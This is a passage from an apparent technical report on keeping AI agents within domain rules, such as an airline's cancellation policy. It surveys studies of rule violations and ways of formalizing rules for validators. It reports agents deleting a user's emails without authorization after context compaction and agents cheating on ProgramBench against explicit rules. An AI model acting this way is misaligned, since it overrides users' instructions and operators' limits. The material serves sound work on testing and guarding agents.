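| **Wrong context** (record shows 20 hours) | The agent cancels. The call passes the gate, but the airline cancels a ticket it should not have. | The agent tells the customer that the policy forbids cancelling. The answer contradicts the policy as applied to the record, yet it is right by accident. |

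In the lower right cell, a validator that checks messages would reject the refusal, and the model might well approve the cancellation on its next attempt. When the record is wrong, the check can turn an accidentally correct answer into an incorrect one.

A gate that looks up the booking itself will catch the error if the model misreads a correct record, but not if the record is wrong, because the gate relies on the same record. It will also miss errors caused by an outdated policy if the operator has put that policy in both the prompt and the gate.

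The rules also don't cover some false statements. Under the test that Tuan and Sanyal propose for FAOS, an output is valid unless the ontology entails that it is false. "You booked 20 hours ago" passes that test for every customer, because no rule in an airline's ontology determines when a particular person bought a ticket. Checking that sentence requires a correct booking record, and ensuring that the record is correct is part of controlling the input.

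### Will better models make output checks unnecessary?

Models keep improving, so ε might become small enough that nobody needs a validator. Research on why models make errors doesn't exclude this. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, analyze base models, which have been through pretraining on a large body of text but no further training. They compare generating a valid response with the simpler task of labelling a given response as valid or erroneous, and they prove a lower bound:

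error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid responses / erroneous responses) − δ

The ratio compares the largest number of valid responses to any prompt with the smallest number of erroneous ones. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration, a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the frequencies in its training text. Pretraining tends to make δ small. The bound applies even when the training text contains no errors. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

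Later training can remove many of these errors, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests make this harder. Most benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores higher than one that admits uncertainty.

None of this implies a minimum violation rate for a deployed agent. Kalai and colleagues say hallucinations (plausible false statements) are inevitable only for base models. A system could avoid them by answering a fixed set of questions from a database, doing arithmetic with a calculator and replying "I don't know" to everything else. The birthday result also concerns facts a model has to remember, whereas the airline agent has the booking record in its context.

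Their bound for multiple-choice questions is closer to the airline case, if the agent must either cancel or refuse and only one of these is right. With two options, the error rate is at least the misclassification rate of the best classifier that can be built from the same family of models. If that classifier separates permitted from forbidden cancellations perfectly, the bound is zero.

Better models avoid some errors that contradict the context. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials, although the word was in the prompt. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one.

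However, reliability varies more between models than their best performance does. Across the 19 models that Wan and colleagues tested, the share of tasks a model completed at least once in five attempts varied by only seven percentage points, while the share it completed all five times varied by 44. Seeing the agent refuse the forbidden cancellation once is therefore poor evidence about ε.

A low ε is enough when violations are minor, reversible and few. If an airline's agent handles 10,000 cancellation requests a month and wrongly cancels 0.1% of them, at $200 per mistake, the expected loss is $2,000 a month. The airline could reasonably decide that a validator isn't worth the expense. The same rate would be unacceptable for an agent that might send a patient's records to a stranger, because a single violation can be unlawful and impossible to undo. *Evaluating large language models for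 accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the journal version of Kalai and colleagues' work, makes a similar distinction between inventing the meaning of an acronym and misstating the capacity of an elevator.

Falling error rates also weaken the case for validators that make mistakes. At ε = 0.1%, the validator described above would catch 83 of the 100 violations in 100,000 outputs and block 1,998 compliant ones, about 24 for each violation caught. As models improve, a validator must block fewer compliant outputs to remain worth using. That is easier for a gate that evaluates an exact formula on a booking record than for a judge that interprets free text.

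Long runs require a very low violation rate per step, ε, which is hard to demonstrate. To keep the chance of any violation in 50 independent steps below 1%, ε can be at most about one in 5,000. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 15,000 test steps without a violation, and the operator would have to repeat the test after changing the model or the prompt.

Such a test also measures the average violation rate over its own cases, while real customers choose what they write. Someone who finds a wording that gets a forbidden cancellation through can reuse it and tell others, and the violation rate for that wording may be close to 100%. A gate that evaluates the formula on the booking record blocks the forbidden call whatever the customer wrote. If people have a reason to look for such wordings, or if even one violation is unacceptable, the operator needs to check every output, however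 low the average rate is.

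## Recorded cases of rules being broken with the right context

When an agent breaks a rule, the operator needs to know the cause before choosing a remedy. Repeating the rule may not help if the model misapplied an exception, but it probably will if the software dropped the rule from a long conversation. The evidence is better for some causes than for others, and some of the recorded failures have since disappeared. Most of the evidence concerns text answers rather than tool calls, which can break a policy without any sign in the conversation.

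### Exceptions to exceptions

Domain rules often have exceptions, and some exceptions have exceptions of their own. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested models on such rules in March and April 2026. They gave each model the full text of the rules and the applicant's details as labelled fields, so it had nothing to look up.

One of their rule books is an invented law about who may crew a spacecraft. Applicants must normally be flight-ready, which means having at least 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence. Those aged 60 or over are exempt, but not for orbital missions. Anyone with at least 1,000 hours is exempt regardless of age or mission. Let A mean that the applicant is flight-ready, B that they are 60 or over, C that the mission is orbital and D that they have 1,000 hours. The applicant meets the requirement if this formula is true:

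(B AND NOT C) OR D OR A

In one case, a 25-year-old with 1,500 hours and no licence applies for a suborbital mission. A is false because the licence is missing, and B is false because of the applicant's age, so the age exemption doesn't apply. D is true, and the formula joins its parts with OR, so one true part is enough for the applicant to qualify. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected the applicant in all three runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in two of three.

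The exception to the age exemption matters only when nothing else helps the applicant. A 62-year-old with 600 hours and no licence qualifies for a suborbital mission but not for an orbital one. Every applicant in the table below qualifies, and the last three columns give the number of correct answers in three runs:

| Applicant | A | B | C | D | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
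| Age 25, 1,500 hours, no licence, suborbital | no | no | no | yes | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Age 59, 1,000 hours, no licence | no | no | either | yes | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Age 60, 999 hours, licence, orbital | yes | yes | yes | no | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Age 22, 1,001 hours, no licence, orbital | no | no | yes | yes | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The 60-year-old is the oddest case. This applicant has a licence and more than 500 hours, and so needs no exemption, yet Opus 4.6 rejected the application every time.

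In March 2026, Opus 4.6 answered 61 of the 68 spacecraft cases correctly (89.7%) and wrongly rejected the other seven. Simpson and colleagues ran each of those seven cases ten more times and got no correct answers. If the model had a 4.2% chance of success on each trial, 70 failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. Retrying or taking a majority vote would therefore not have corrected these errors.

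They then tried a revised prompt, which told the model to evaluate each exemption independently and warned it about chains of exceptions. Wrongful rejections fell from seven to four, but the model now approved 20 applicants it should have rejected, some with only 499 hours and some with expired medical certificates. Accuracy dropped to 64.7% (44 of 68). They tested only one rewording, and another might work better. For an airline, a similar shift would replace wrongful refusals with forbidden cancellations, which are harder to undo.

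Most of these failures had disappeared by April. With the same prompt and test program, Opus 4.6 answered 67 of the 68 cases correctly, though its name was unchanged and no new version had been announced. GPT-5.4 missed two of 58 construction insurance cases in March but solved all 58, plus 16 new ones, in April. Sonnet 4.6 did slightly worse on the spacecraft cases, dropping from 62 correct to 60.

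Simpson and colleagues attribute the changes to silent updates by the model providers. The 70 repeat trials make luck an unlikely explanation for the change in Opus 4.6, but an unnoticed difference in the test set-up is harder to rule out. An earlier version of their paper reported a score of 27% for GPT-5.3 on one set of cases instead of the correct 64%, because their software had cut off some answers. They also withdrew a result about GPT-5.4 that they could not reproduce. Whatever the cause, a violation rate measured in March may not hold in April, even if the operator changes nothing.

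To see whether the problem persisted in harder cases, they wrote 20 more about construction insurance. The policy never pays to repair a defective part. It covers damage that the part's failure causes to other property, but normally not damage that builders do to reach the part. If the project is worth at least £100 million, the policy also covers damage done to reach the part, unless the defect is in the design. If the project is worth at least £500 million, it covers that damage even for design defects.

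Claude Opus 4.7 solved 18 of the 20 cases, and Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 solved 19 each. All three failed the same case, a claim on a £200 million project. The project was large enough to restore the cover, but the claim had already failed an earlier condition, so the policy excluded the payment that the models approved. Opus 4.7's other error was on a £499 million project, just below a threshold. GPT-5.4 made its error at its default setting, where it answered immediately. When set to "low" reasoning effort, it reasoned before answering and solved all 20 cases.

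One or two errors in 20 deliberately difficult cases aren't enough to rank these models or predict their performance on ordinary claims. The lead author, who is not a lawyer, wrote the expected answers, and no insurance specialist validated them. The cases do suggest that models from the spring of 2026 still sometimes make errors about which condition comes first.

The three authors also have a commercial interest in these failures. They work for Aethis, which develops a competing program that evaluates formulas like the one above. The program scored 100% on the 225 cases in the main benchmark, but this shows only that its answers agreed with the rules its makers had encoded, not that the encoding matches the law.

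LegalBench, a public collection of legal reasoning tasks, is a fairer test because outsiders wrote it. Here a language model first has to extract the facts from a text, after which Aethis's program applies the rule. With Sonnet 4.6 doing the extraction, this combination answered 900 of 949 cases correctly:

| System | All nine tasks (949 cases) | Three chosen tasks (99 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 with Aethis's program | 94.8% | 97.0% |
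| Opus 4.7 alone | 92.6% | 88.9% |
| Sonnet 4.6 alone | 91.8% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 62.7% | 89.9% |

GPT-5.4's low overall figure is mostly due to the prompt's format. In one task it answered "yes" to 304 of 308 contract clauses. When the testers removed the worked examples from the prompt, its accuracy on half of those clauses rose from 53.9% to 92.9%.

Aethis picked the three tasks in the last column because they require the model to combine several conditions, which suits the program. Its staff had also seen the test cases while tuning the system. On the six tasks Aethis drew at random, the program's lead over the two Claude models was not statistically significant. These results support using a program when a rule has several interacting conditions, but give little reason to add one for simpler questions, such as whether a contract contains a certain kind of clause.

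The errors on the spacecraft rule more likely come from the difficulty of working out which exception overrides which than from the number of reasoning steps alone. The rule has only four conditions, and *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) reports that most of the sixteen open-weight models tested in November 2026 stayed at or near perfect accuracy on chains of up to 64 logical steps. At 128 steps, some models that reason before answering began to fail, and one fell to 70%.

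### Rules that drop out of the context

A rule in the original input can be missing from the text the model later reads. Every model has a context window, a limit on the number of tokens it can take in at once, and long sessions can exceed it. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes compaction, in which the software replaces a history that has grown too long with a shorter version, usually a summary written by a model, and the agent continues from there. If the shorter version leaves something out, the model doesn't see it again in that session unless someone restates it or the agent looks it up.

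Whether a rule survives compaction depends partly on where it appears. In the agent software used in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), compaction keeps the system prompt and replaces the rest of the conversation with a summary. An airline policy in the system prompt would therefore survive, but a policy that the agent found with a search tool, or a rule that a supervisor typed during the conversation, would survive only if the summary included it.

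Suppose that early in a long session, an agent looks up the cancellation policy and the 30-hour booking. The summary later reads, "Customer wants to cancel a basic economy booking. Policy and booking retrieved. Next step: process the request." This is accurate but omits the 24-hour limit and the booking time. The model may then cancel the ticket, and an investigator who reads the full log will find that the agent had the right rule and facts.

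In August 2026, Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested a similar case in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They were responding to an incident that February, when an AI assistant began deleting a user's emails even though the user had told it to confirm before acting. They asked an agent built on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete and instructed it, "don't act until I tell you to". Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it, and a scripted message then told the agent to continue but did not authorize any deletion.

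The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions, but it deleted emails after compaction in 30 of them. The summary omitted the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of these (37%), compared with two of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the instruction (8%).

The researchers also repeated the 100 sessions with the instruction restated in the first message after compaction. This prevented more than half of the violations, but the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions even though the instruction was in its context.

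In a larger test, Wang and colleagues planted instructions of this kind in long conversations, then compacted the conversations in several ways. On average, only 17% of the instructions survived. Even with one model, GPT-5.4-mini, survival ranged from 6.7% to 98% depending on the conversations. Instructions were generally more likely to survive if they came late in the conversation, and repeating them or marking them as important also helped. With one summarizer, adding the words "This is an important constraint" raised survival from 9% to 22%.

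Losses also occur with stronger models. In October 2026, Salle and colleagues reported tests on ProgramBench, in which an agent has to recreate an existing program from scratch. The task's first message contains three rules against cheating: the agent must not copy the original, use the internet or submit anything derived from the original. The request for a summary explicitly asks for constraints that should persist, but the models still left out many of them:

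| Model writing the summary | Rules missing from an average summary, out of 3 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 |

Each new summary draws on the previous one, so a lost rule rarely returns. Across the models, the summaries had lost an average of 0.92 rules after the first compaction and 1.93 after the tenth. The experiment triggered compaction much earlier than models that can take in a million tokens need it, so ten compactions in one run would be unusual for those models. However, even one compaction lost nearly a third of the rules.

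Agents don't always break a rule that is missing from their context, and a missing rule can't explain violations that began before it was lost. In the ProgramBench runs where agents cheated, they began before the first compaction. An operator who monitors success rates would not notice that rules had been lost, because compacting earlier and more often made no measurable difference to the task scores of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. These agents can reread their work in files, but the rules exist only in the conversation.

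Domain rules seem to be the kind of instruction that summaries lose most often. Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real sessions between programmers and coding agents, in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The summaries lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suspect that summaries focus on what an agent needs to continue its task, and an agent can continue without knowing what it must not do. A cancellation policy consists mainly of such limits.

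In the real sessions, 81% of instructions survived, far more than the 17% in Wang and colleagues' test. Differences between the tests probably explain much of the gap. Wang and colleagues usually stated an instruction once, at the start of about 100,000 tokens of often unrelated material. They used mostly smaller open-weight models, and two of their methods only cut or filtered the text and kept almost no instructions. In the real sessions, users gave instructions about the work in progress, so the higher figure is a better guide to coding agents in normal use, though neither study covered customer service.

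This failure has an effective remedy on the input side. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message, copy any standing instructions into a separate list and attach the list to every summary. More than 90% of instructions then survived. Given one option that complied with the instructions and one that violated them, a model chose the compliant one in 93% to 96% of cases, up from about 54%. An operator whose rules are fixed can simply put them back into the prompt after each compaction.

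### Long inputs and competing statements

Keeping every rule in the context makes the input longer, which may make the model worse at applying the rules. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to separate a model's ability to find information from its ability to use it. They inserted irrelevant text between the information and the question in short problems, and separately asked the model to recite the information word for word.

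When Du and colleagues added 30,000 tokens to exam questions, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 questions exactly, but its accuracy in answering them was 24.2% lower than with the short versions. Accuracy also fell when the added text was only blank space, and when the software hid the added tokens from the model completely, leaving a gap in the position numbering. Across five models, they report losses of 13.9% to 85%.

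The larger commercial models of the time were mostly less affected. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost one percentage point on the exam questions and nothing on a task of adding three numbers. Gemini 2.0 improved on school mathematics problems. A Claude model lost 67.6 points on the exam questions, but the published results list identical figures for two of that model's other tasks, so they may include a copying error.

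In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (November 2026) disputed the explanation. Liu hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a long text and asked small open-weight models for the code. When the rest of the text was neutral, Qwen2.5-1.5B found the code at least 96% of the time, even at 32,000 tokens. When the rest consisted of similar sentences, some of which gave a different code for the river, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. Similar sentences about other things lowered accuracy only slightly.

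The proposed mechanism is attention, the calculation that determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. The model gives each earlier token a score, and the share of attention that the relevant sentence receives is

a = e^s / (e^s + the sum of e^(score) over all other tokens)

where s is the score of the relevant sentence, treated here as a single token. If s is 8, then e^s is about 2,981. A thousand neutral tokens with a score of 0 add 1,000 to the denominator and leave the sentence with 75% of the attention. Three rival sentences that also score 8 leave it with only 25%. In Liu's measurements, the attention left on the right sentence accounted for 35% to 58% of the variation in how badly the models did, and the length of the text for 2% to 8%. Liu did not change the attention directly, so this is a correlation.

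Nothing in the test's text indicates which code for the river is right, so a careful human reader would also have to guess. Part of the drop therefore reflects the contradictory input and not a weakness of the model. Either way, if an operator's prompt contains both last year's cancellation policy with a 48-hour limit and the current one with a 24-hour limit, the model may apply the wrong one. A long baggage policy in the same prompt is probably much less risky.

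Liu also cast doubt on the experiment with hidden tokens. In the test with the secret code, hiding the added text lowered performance by 46 percentage points at 32,000 tokens, while leaving the same text visible did not lower it. Models rarely see large gaps in position numbers during training, so the gaps may have caused the loss that Du and colleagues attributed to length.

This doesn't settle the question for tasks that require reasoning. Qwen2.5-1.5B normally scored 59.1% on exam questions. With 4,096 added tokens, it scored 57.5% when the tokens were neutral text and 36.0% when they were blank space. Liu accepts that length may still affect reasoning, and applying a cancellation rule is closer to reasoning than to finding a code.

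*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) describes a test from October that is closer to rule-following. Models had to derive conclusions from sets of facts and rules. In the first version, deeper proofs came with longer contexts, so their effects could not be separated. The researchers then asked questions of different difficulty about the same context. Longer contexts and deeper proofs each lowered accuracy, by comparable amounts. The extra material consisted of related facts and rules rather than neutral filler, which also makes it more like a real policy document.

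Large models released in 2026 still have trouble with long inputs. *General Decision Models* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 both lost accuracy on inputs of more than 16,000 tokens in LongBench, a set of long-document tasks. In another test, both models used information near the middle of the context least. Longer documents also contain more distracting material, so these results don't show that length itself is responsible. The results suggest placing a decisive rule near the beginning or end of the prompt.

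Shortening the context is a risky general remedy. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compares agents working with their natural context, a compressed one and one padded with extra text, on tasks of 2 to 32 steps. Each time the number of steps doubled, the odds of success fell by about a third with the natural context and by half with the compressed one. Compression probably removed information that later steps needed. Padding lowered performance overall, but success declined with the number of steps at about the same rate as with the natural context.

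Du and colleagues propose a more selective method. The model first recites the relevant passages, and the software puts only those passages and the question into a new prompt. When about 26,000 tokens of text were added to school mathematics problems, this method raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained at most about four points on a different test. An airline's agent could copy out the cancellation clause and the booking details in this way before deciding. The method works only if the model copies the right clause, which it could omit just as a summary could.

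### Rules the model finds implausible

An airline's policy may contradict what a model learned in training, for example by allowing only 12 hours for free cancellation when most airlines in the training data allow 24. Earlier researchers warned that models may correct or ignore information that conflicts with what they remember. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues looked for this effect in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (September 2026) and found very little of it.

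Researchers gave nine open-weight models short lists of facts about local Czech and Slovak matters and asked for sentences expressing exactly those facts. Some lists were true, some were false because the researchers had swapped in other names or dates, and some described invented people and places. Another model, Kimi K3, then scored each sentence from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to its list. Sentences written from true lists averaged 4.49, and those written from false lists averaged 4.44.

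In individual cases, Llama 4 Scout broke explicit instructions to use only the data provided. When a list gave the date of the Battle of White Mountain as 2013, the model wrote 1620, the correct year. It also rejected 1848 as the release date of a singer's album because the singer had not yet been born. Both corrections were sensible, but the same behavior could introduce errors when the data is a company's records, where a surprising value may well be right.

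The penalty for false lists was 0.049 points when Kimi K3 scored the sentences, but 0.177 when DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview scored the same ones. Kimi K3's scores agreed much more with human ratings, so the smaller figure is more credible. Some earlier reports of a strong effect may also have overstated it because of their grader, if they relied on a single model as a judge without checking it carefully.

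The small average might also mean that the models didn't notice the false facts. When asked to sort the lists into true, false and invented, even the best model was right only 54% of the time, so Kochelka and colleagues also grouped the lists by what each model believed about them. Large models were almost equally faithful to lists they considered true (4.94) and false (4.92). Only the small models were clearly less faithful to lists they considered false (3.44) than to lists they considered true (3.88).

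Disbelief therefore appears to be a minor cause of violations in larger models, at least when the task is to repeat information. This study did not test the harder task of applying an unusual rule to a case, and it included none of the leading commercial models. An operator with unusual terms can check for the problem with fairly little effort by running the same cases twice, once with the real limit and once with a more common one, and comparing the error rates.

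### Many instructions at once

A company's prompt may contain dozens of instructions about content, format, tone and procedure. Small error rates add up across instructions, as they do across the steps of a long run. If a model follows each of 20 instructions 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it follows all 20 in only 67% of its answers.

Tripathi, Allu and Ahmed (2026), in *The Instruction Gap*, counted violations in a setting like this. They gave 13 models the instructions for one of five roles, such as IT support agent, together with a user's question and some relevant documents. Another model then checked each answer against the instructions. Over 600 questions, the totals ranged from 660 violations for GPT-5 to 1,330 for Gemini 2.0 Flash:

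| Model | Violations in 600 answers | Average per answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (medium reasoning effort) | 660 | 1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 731 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 756 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 1,121 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1,330 | 2.2 |

These figures count broken instructions, and one answer can break several, so they are not violation rates. The totals also mix serious breaches with trivial ones, so an answer outside the agent's permitted subjects counts the same as one in the wrong tone.

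The grader, Claude Sonnet 4, was also one of the models tested. Tripathi and colleagues chose it because it agreed most closely with human evaluators in a preliminary check, but they don't say how often it agreed. They work for Yellow.ai, a company that sells AI agents to businesses, and the questions came from the company's internal benchmark.

The study by Tripathi and colleagues is relevant to the idea that too many instructions overload a model, but it can't confirm this because they did not vary the number of instructions. A test would give the same model the same questions with, for example, 5, 20 and 50 instructions. Their results show only that models often broke instructions when they had many to follow. The researchers suggest that long documents in the prompt may draw attention away from the instructions, which is plausible, but they did not test this either.

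Reasoning before answering slightly reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's violations, from 1,202 to 1,094. The differences between older and newer models were much larger. All these totals come from models released by 2025, so those for current models are probably lower. The problem had not disappeared by August 2026, since GPT-5.4 still failed some of the airline refusal tasks in Kang and colleagues' test. That test used a full airline policy, but we can't tell from it whether the number of rules caused the failures.

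A program can easily check the length of an answer or the presence of a required sentence, so the operator doesn't have to rely on the model alone to follow those instructions. A program can check a refund condition only if someone can state that condition precisely enough.

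## Turning domain rules into machine-checkable form

Formalizing a rule means translating it from ordinary language into logic or code. Translating even the short cancellation rule requires decisions that the airline's policy leaves open, and a mistake here affects every case the validator handles.

### The cancellation rule as a formula

For a basic economy ticket, the rule depends on five inputs. The program needs an exact definition of each one and a place to get its value.

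| Input | Meaning | The 30-hour booking |
|---|---|---|
| flown | The customer has flown at least one segment | false |
| age | Minutes since the booking | 1,800 |
| cancelled | The airline has cancelled the flight | false |
| insured | The customer has travel insurance | false |
| covered | The insurance covers the reason for cancelling | no value, since there is no insurance |

The rule is then

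may cancel = NOT flown AND (age ≤ 1,440 OR cancelled OR (insured AND covered))

and for the 30-hour booking it works out as

NOT false AND (1,800 ≤ 1,440 OR false OR (false AND covered))
= true AND (false OR false OR false)
= false

The missing value for "covered" does not affect the result, because "false AND anything" is false. Such formulas also work for longer documents. *PolicyGuard* (2026) applies them to a company's 95 guidelines for non-disclosure agreements and extracts the inputs from the text of each contract.

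The formula settles points that the policy leaves open. Barres and colleagues wrote "within the last 24 hrs", which could include or exclude a booking made exactly 24 hours ago, and the formula includes it. If the program stored whole hours and rounded down, a booking made 24 hours and 50 minutes ago would also count as 24 hours old and pass the check. A single true or false result also omits the policy's instruction to transfer a customer who has already flown a segment, rather than just refuse the request.

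Rewriting a rule can easily change its conditions. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) includes a prompt that restates the cancellation rule as a checklist. The checklist covers whether the customer bought insurance but not whether the insurance covers the reason for cancelling, so anyone with a policy could cancel because their plans changed. Another item is whether the customer is cancelling because the airline cancelled the flight, which a program could answer from the customer's word alone. A third is whether any flight has departed, which would count against a customer who missed the first flight and has not flown at all. A model using the checklist might still notice a problem, but a program written from it would approve every insured customer whose first flight had not yet departed.

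### Five languages for rules

Operators can write domain rules in ordinary program code or in a language designed for constraints. Common choices of constraint language are JSON Schema, SHACL, OWL, SMT and Cedar, which differ in what they can calculate and how they handle missing facts.

JSON is the text format in which models usually write tool calls, and JSON Schema describes which JSON documents are acceptable:

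```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "required": ["reservation_id", "age_minutes"],
  "properties": {
    "reservation_id": { "type": "string" },
    "age_minutes": { "type": "number", "maximum": 1440 }
  }
}
```

This schema rejects the 30-hour booking, whose age is 1,800 minutes. But JSON Schema can't subtract one time from another or look up a booking, so another program has to supply the age. That program should not take the number from the model, which might wrongly write 1,200. The schema also has to list "age_minutes" as a required field, because otherwise a request that leaves out the age passes.

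SHACL (Shapes Constraint Language) and OWL (Web Ontology Language) both work on facts stored as a graph, such as "booking 17 has booking time 9 a.m." Each can express the requirement that every booking has at least one booking time. In SHACL:

```
ex:BookingShape a sh:NodeShape ;
  sh:targetClass ex:Booking ;
  sh:property [ sh:path ex:bookedAt ; sh:minCount 1 ] .
```

In OWL:

```
SubClassOf( ex:Booking DataMinCardinality( 1 ex:bookedAt ) )
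```

Suppose every booking must have a time, but booking 17 has none on record. A SHACL validator reports a violation because it makes a closed-world check here, treating whatever is not on record as absent or false. An OWL reasoner reports no violation and infers that the booking has an unrecorded time, because OWL makes the open-world assumption, which treats whatever is not on record as unknown. This makes OWL suitable for combining definitions from several incomplete sources, but poor at detecting missing data.

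SMT stands for satisfiability modulo theories. An SMT solver takes a set of formulas, which may include arithmetic, and determines whether any values make them all true. To test the forbidden cancellation, one states the rule, the facts and the claim that the customer may cancel:

```
(declare-const age Real)
(declare-const flown Bool)
(declare-const cancelled Bool)
(declare-const insured Bool)
(declare-const covered Bool)
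(define-fun may-cancel () Bool
  (and (not flown)
       (or (<= age 1440.0) cancelled (and insured covered))))
(assert (and (= age 1800.0) (not flown)
             (not cancelled) (not insured)))
(assert may-cancel)
(check-sat)
```

The solver returns "unsat", meaning no values satisfy all of these constraints, so the rule and the facts exclude the cancellation. A solver can also check all possible bookings at once. For example, it can check whether "age ≤ 1,440" and "age < 1,440" ever give different results, and it returns the one age at which they do, 1,440 minutes.

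Cedar, which AWS released as open source, is a language for deciding who may do what:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"cancelBooking", resource)
when {
  !resource.flown &&
  (resource.ageMinutes <= 1440 ||
   resource.airlineCancelled ||
   (resource.insured && context.reasonCovered))
};
```

Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026) explain in *AUTOCEDAR* that Cedar allows a request only if at least one "permit" rule applies and no "forbid" rule does, so it denies anything the policy leaves out. Cedar also comes with a tool that translates policies into SMT formulas and determines whether two policies allow exactly the same requests.

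| Language | Question it answers | Can it hold the cancellation rule? | If the booking's age or time is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON Schema | Does this document have the right form? | Yes, if a program supplies the age | Passes, unless the schema requires the field |
| SHACL | Do the recorded facts fit these shapes? | Yes, with a supplied age or an added query that subtracts the times | Fails, if the shape requires a value |
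| OWL | What follows from these definitions and facts? | Yes, with a supplied age and every negative fact stated | The question stays open |
| SMT | Can these formulas all be true together? | Yes | Every possible value is considered |
| Cedar | Does the policy allow this request? | Yes, with a supplied age | The rule causes an error and Cedar skips it |

Cedar skips any rule that causes an error. This is safe for "permit" rules, because skipping one leads to a refusal, but if Cedar skips a "forbid" rule, the call may go through. Yu and colleagues found the same asymmetry in their own rule format. When a fact is missing, a precondition that depends on it blocks the call, but a prohibition lets the call through. Their program therefore uses preconditions where possible for rules about confirmation and authorization.

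For a gate on cancellations, Cedar or ordinary code is probably the simplest choice, with JSON Schema in front of it to reject malformed calls. A solver is more useful before the gate runs, for comparing versions of the rules and finding contradictions. None of these languages keeps a record of earlier steps by itself, so rules about the order of actions need an additional mechanism, which belongs with the gates on tool calls.

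### What "valid" can mean

A set of rules and facts may prove a statement, refute it or do neither. As noted earlier, Tuan and Sanyal count an answer as valid unless the ontology refutes it. With O for the ontology and a for the answer:

valid(a) if and only if O does not entail NOT a

Where the ontology is silent, this test accepts even statements that look like plain contradictions. Suppose the ontology gives basic economy a cancellation window of 24 hours, and the agent tells a customer that the window is 48 hours. A person would see a conflict at once. In logic there is none, because nothing in the ontology prevents a ticket from having two windows. The ontology needs a second statement:

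```
DataPropertyAssertion( ex:windowHours ex:BasicEconomy "24"^^xsd:integer )
FunctionalDataProperty( ex:windowHours )
```

The second line limits each fare to one window, so 24 and 48 conflict and the reasoner rejects the answer "the window is 48 hours", which would otherwise be valid. An ontology would need a line like this for every fee, limit and deadline that can have only one value.

OWL also does not assume that different names refer to different things. For example, an ontology may allow each booking only one cabin. If the record lists "basic economy" and the model writes "business", a reasoner may conclude that these are two names for the same cabin. It finds a contradiction only if the ontology also declares them different.

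A stricter test accepts an answer only if the rules and facts prove it. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (Hall and Eiers, 2026) uses this test in VERIMED, a system for checking the safety requirements of medical devices. A solver receives the rules, the facts of the case and the negation of the answer. If these cannot all be true together, the answer follows from the rules and facts. Otherwise, the solver returns a counterexample, which is a situation that fits the rules and facts but not the answer.

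This test rejects the 48-hour window with or without the extra line. It also rejects "your flight leaves from gate 12", even if it is true, unless the facts include gate numbers. Closed-world checks fall between these two tests because they accept a negative statement when there is no record of the opposite. In the table below, the rules give a 24-hour window and the booking record has no entry about insurance.

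| Statement | Accept unless refuted | Accept only if proved | Closed-world |
|---|---|---|---|
| The window is 24 hours | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| The window is 48 hours | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| The window is 48 hours, when the rules allow only one window | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| You have no travel insurance | accepts | rejects | accepts |
| You have travel insurance | accepts | rejects | rejects |

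A closed-world check can wrongly allow an action as well as wrongly refuse one. If the insurance entry is missing, the gate treats it as "no insurance" and refuses, which is the safer mistake. But if the flight history is missing, the gate treats it as "no segment flown", which satisfies a condition for cancelling. An operator can avoid this by requiring the history to be present before the gate evaluates the formula. A gate on tool calls should require proof, allowing a cancellation only if the rules and the record establish that the customer may cancel.

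Both logical tests depend on a rule base that doesn't contradict itself. A contradiction entails every statement and its negation, so "accept only if proved" would accept everything and Tuan and Sanyal's test would reject everything. A contradiction can arise if last year's 48-hour rule stays in the rule base beside the current one. Hall and Eiers therefore have the solver check that all the rules can be true together before they use any of them.

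### A definition of compliance that penalizes true answers

Tuan and Sanyal also define compliance in terms of an answer's content. An answer complies if it meets four conditions:

- The ontology defines every domain term in the answer.
- Every value the answer gives for a metric lies within the range that the ontology defines.
- Every workflow it mentions follows the ontology's patterns for handing work from one role to another.
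- Every regulatory claim refers to a framework in the ontology.

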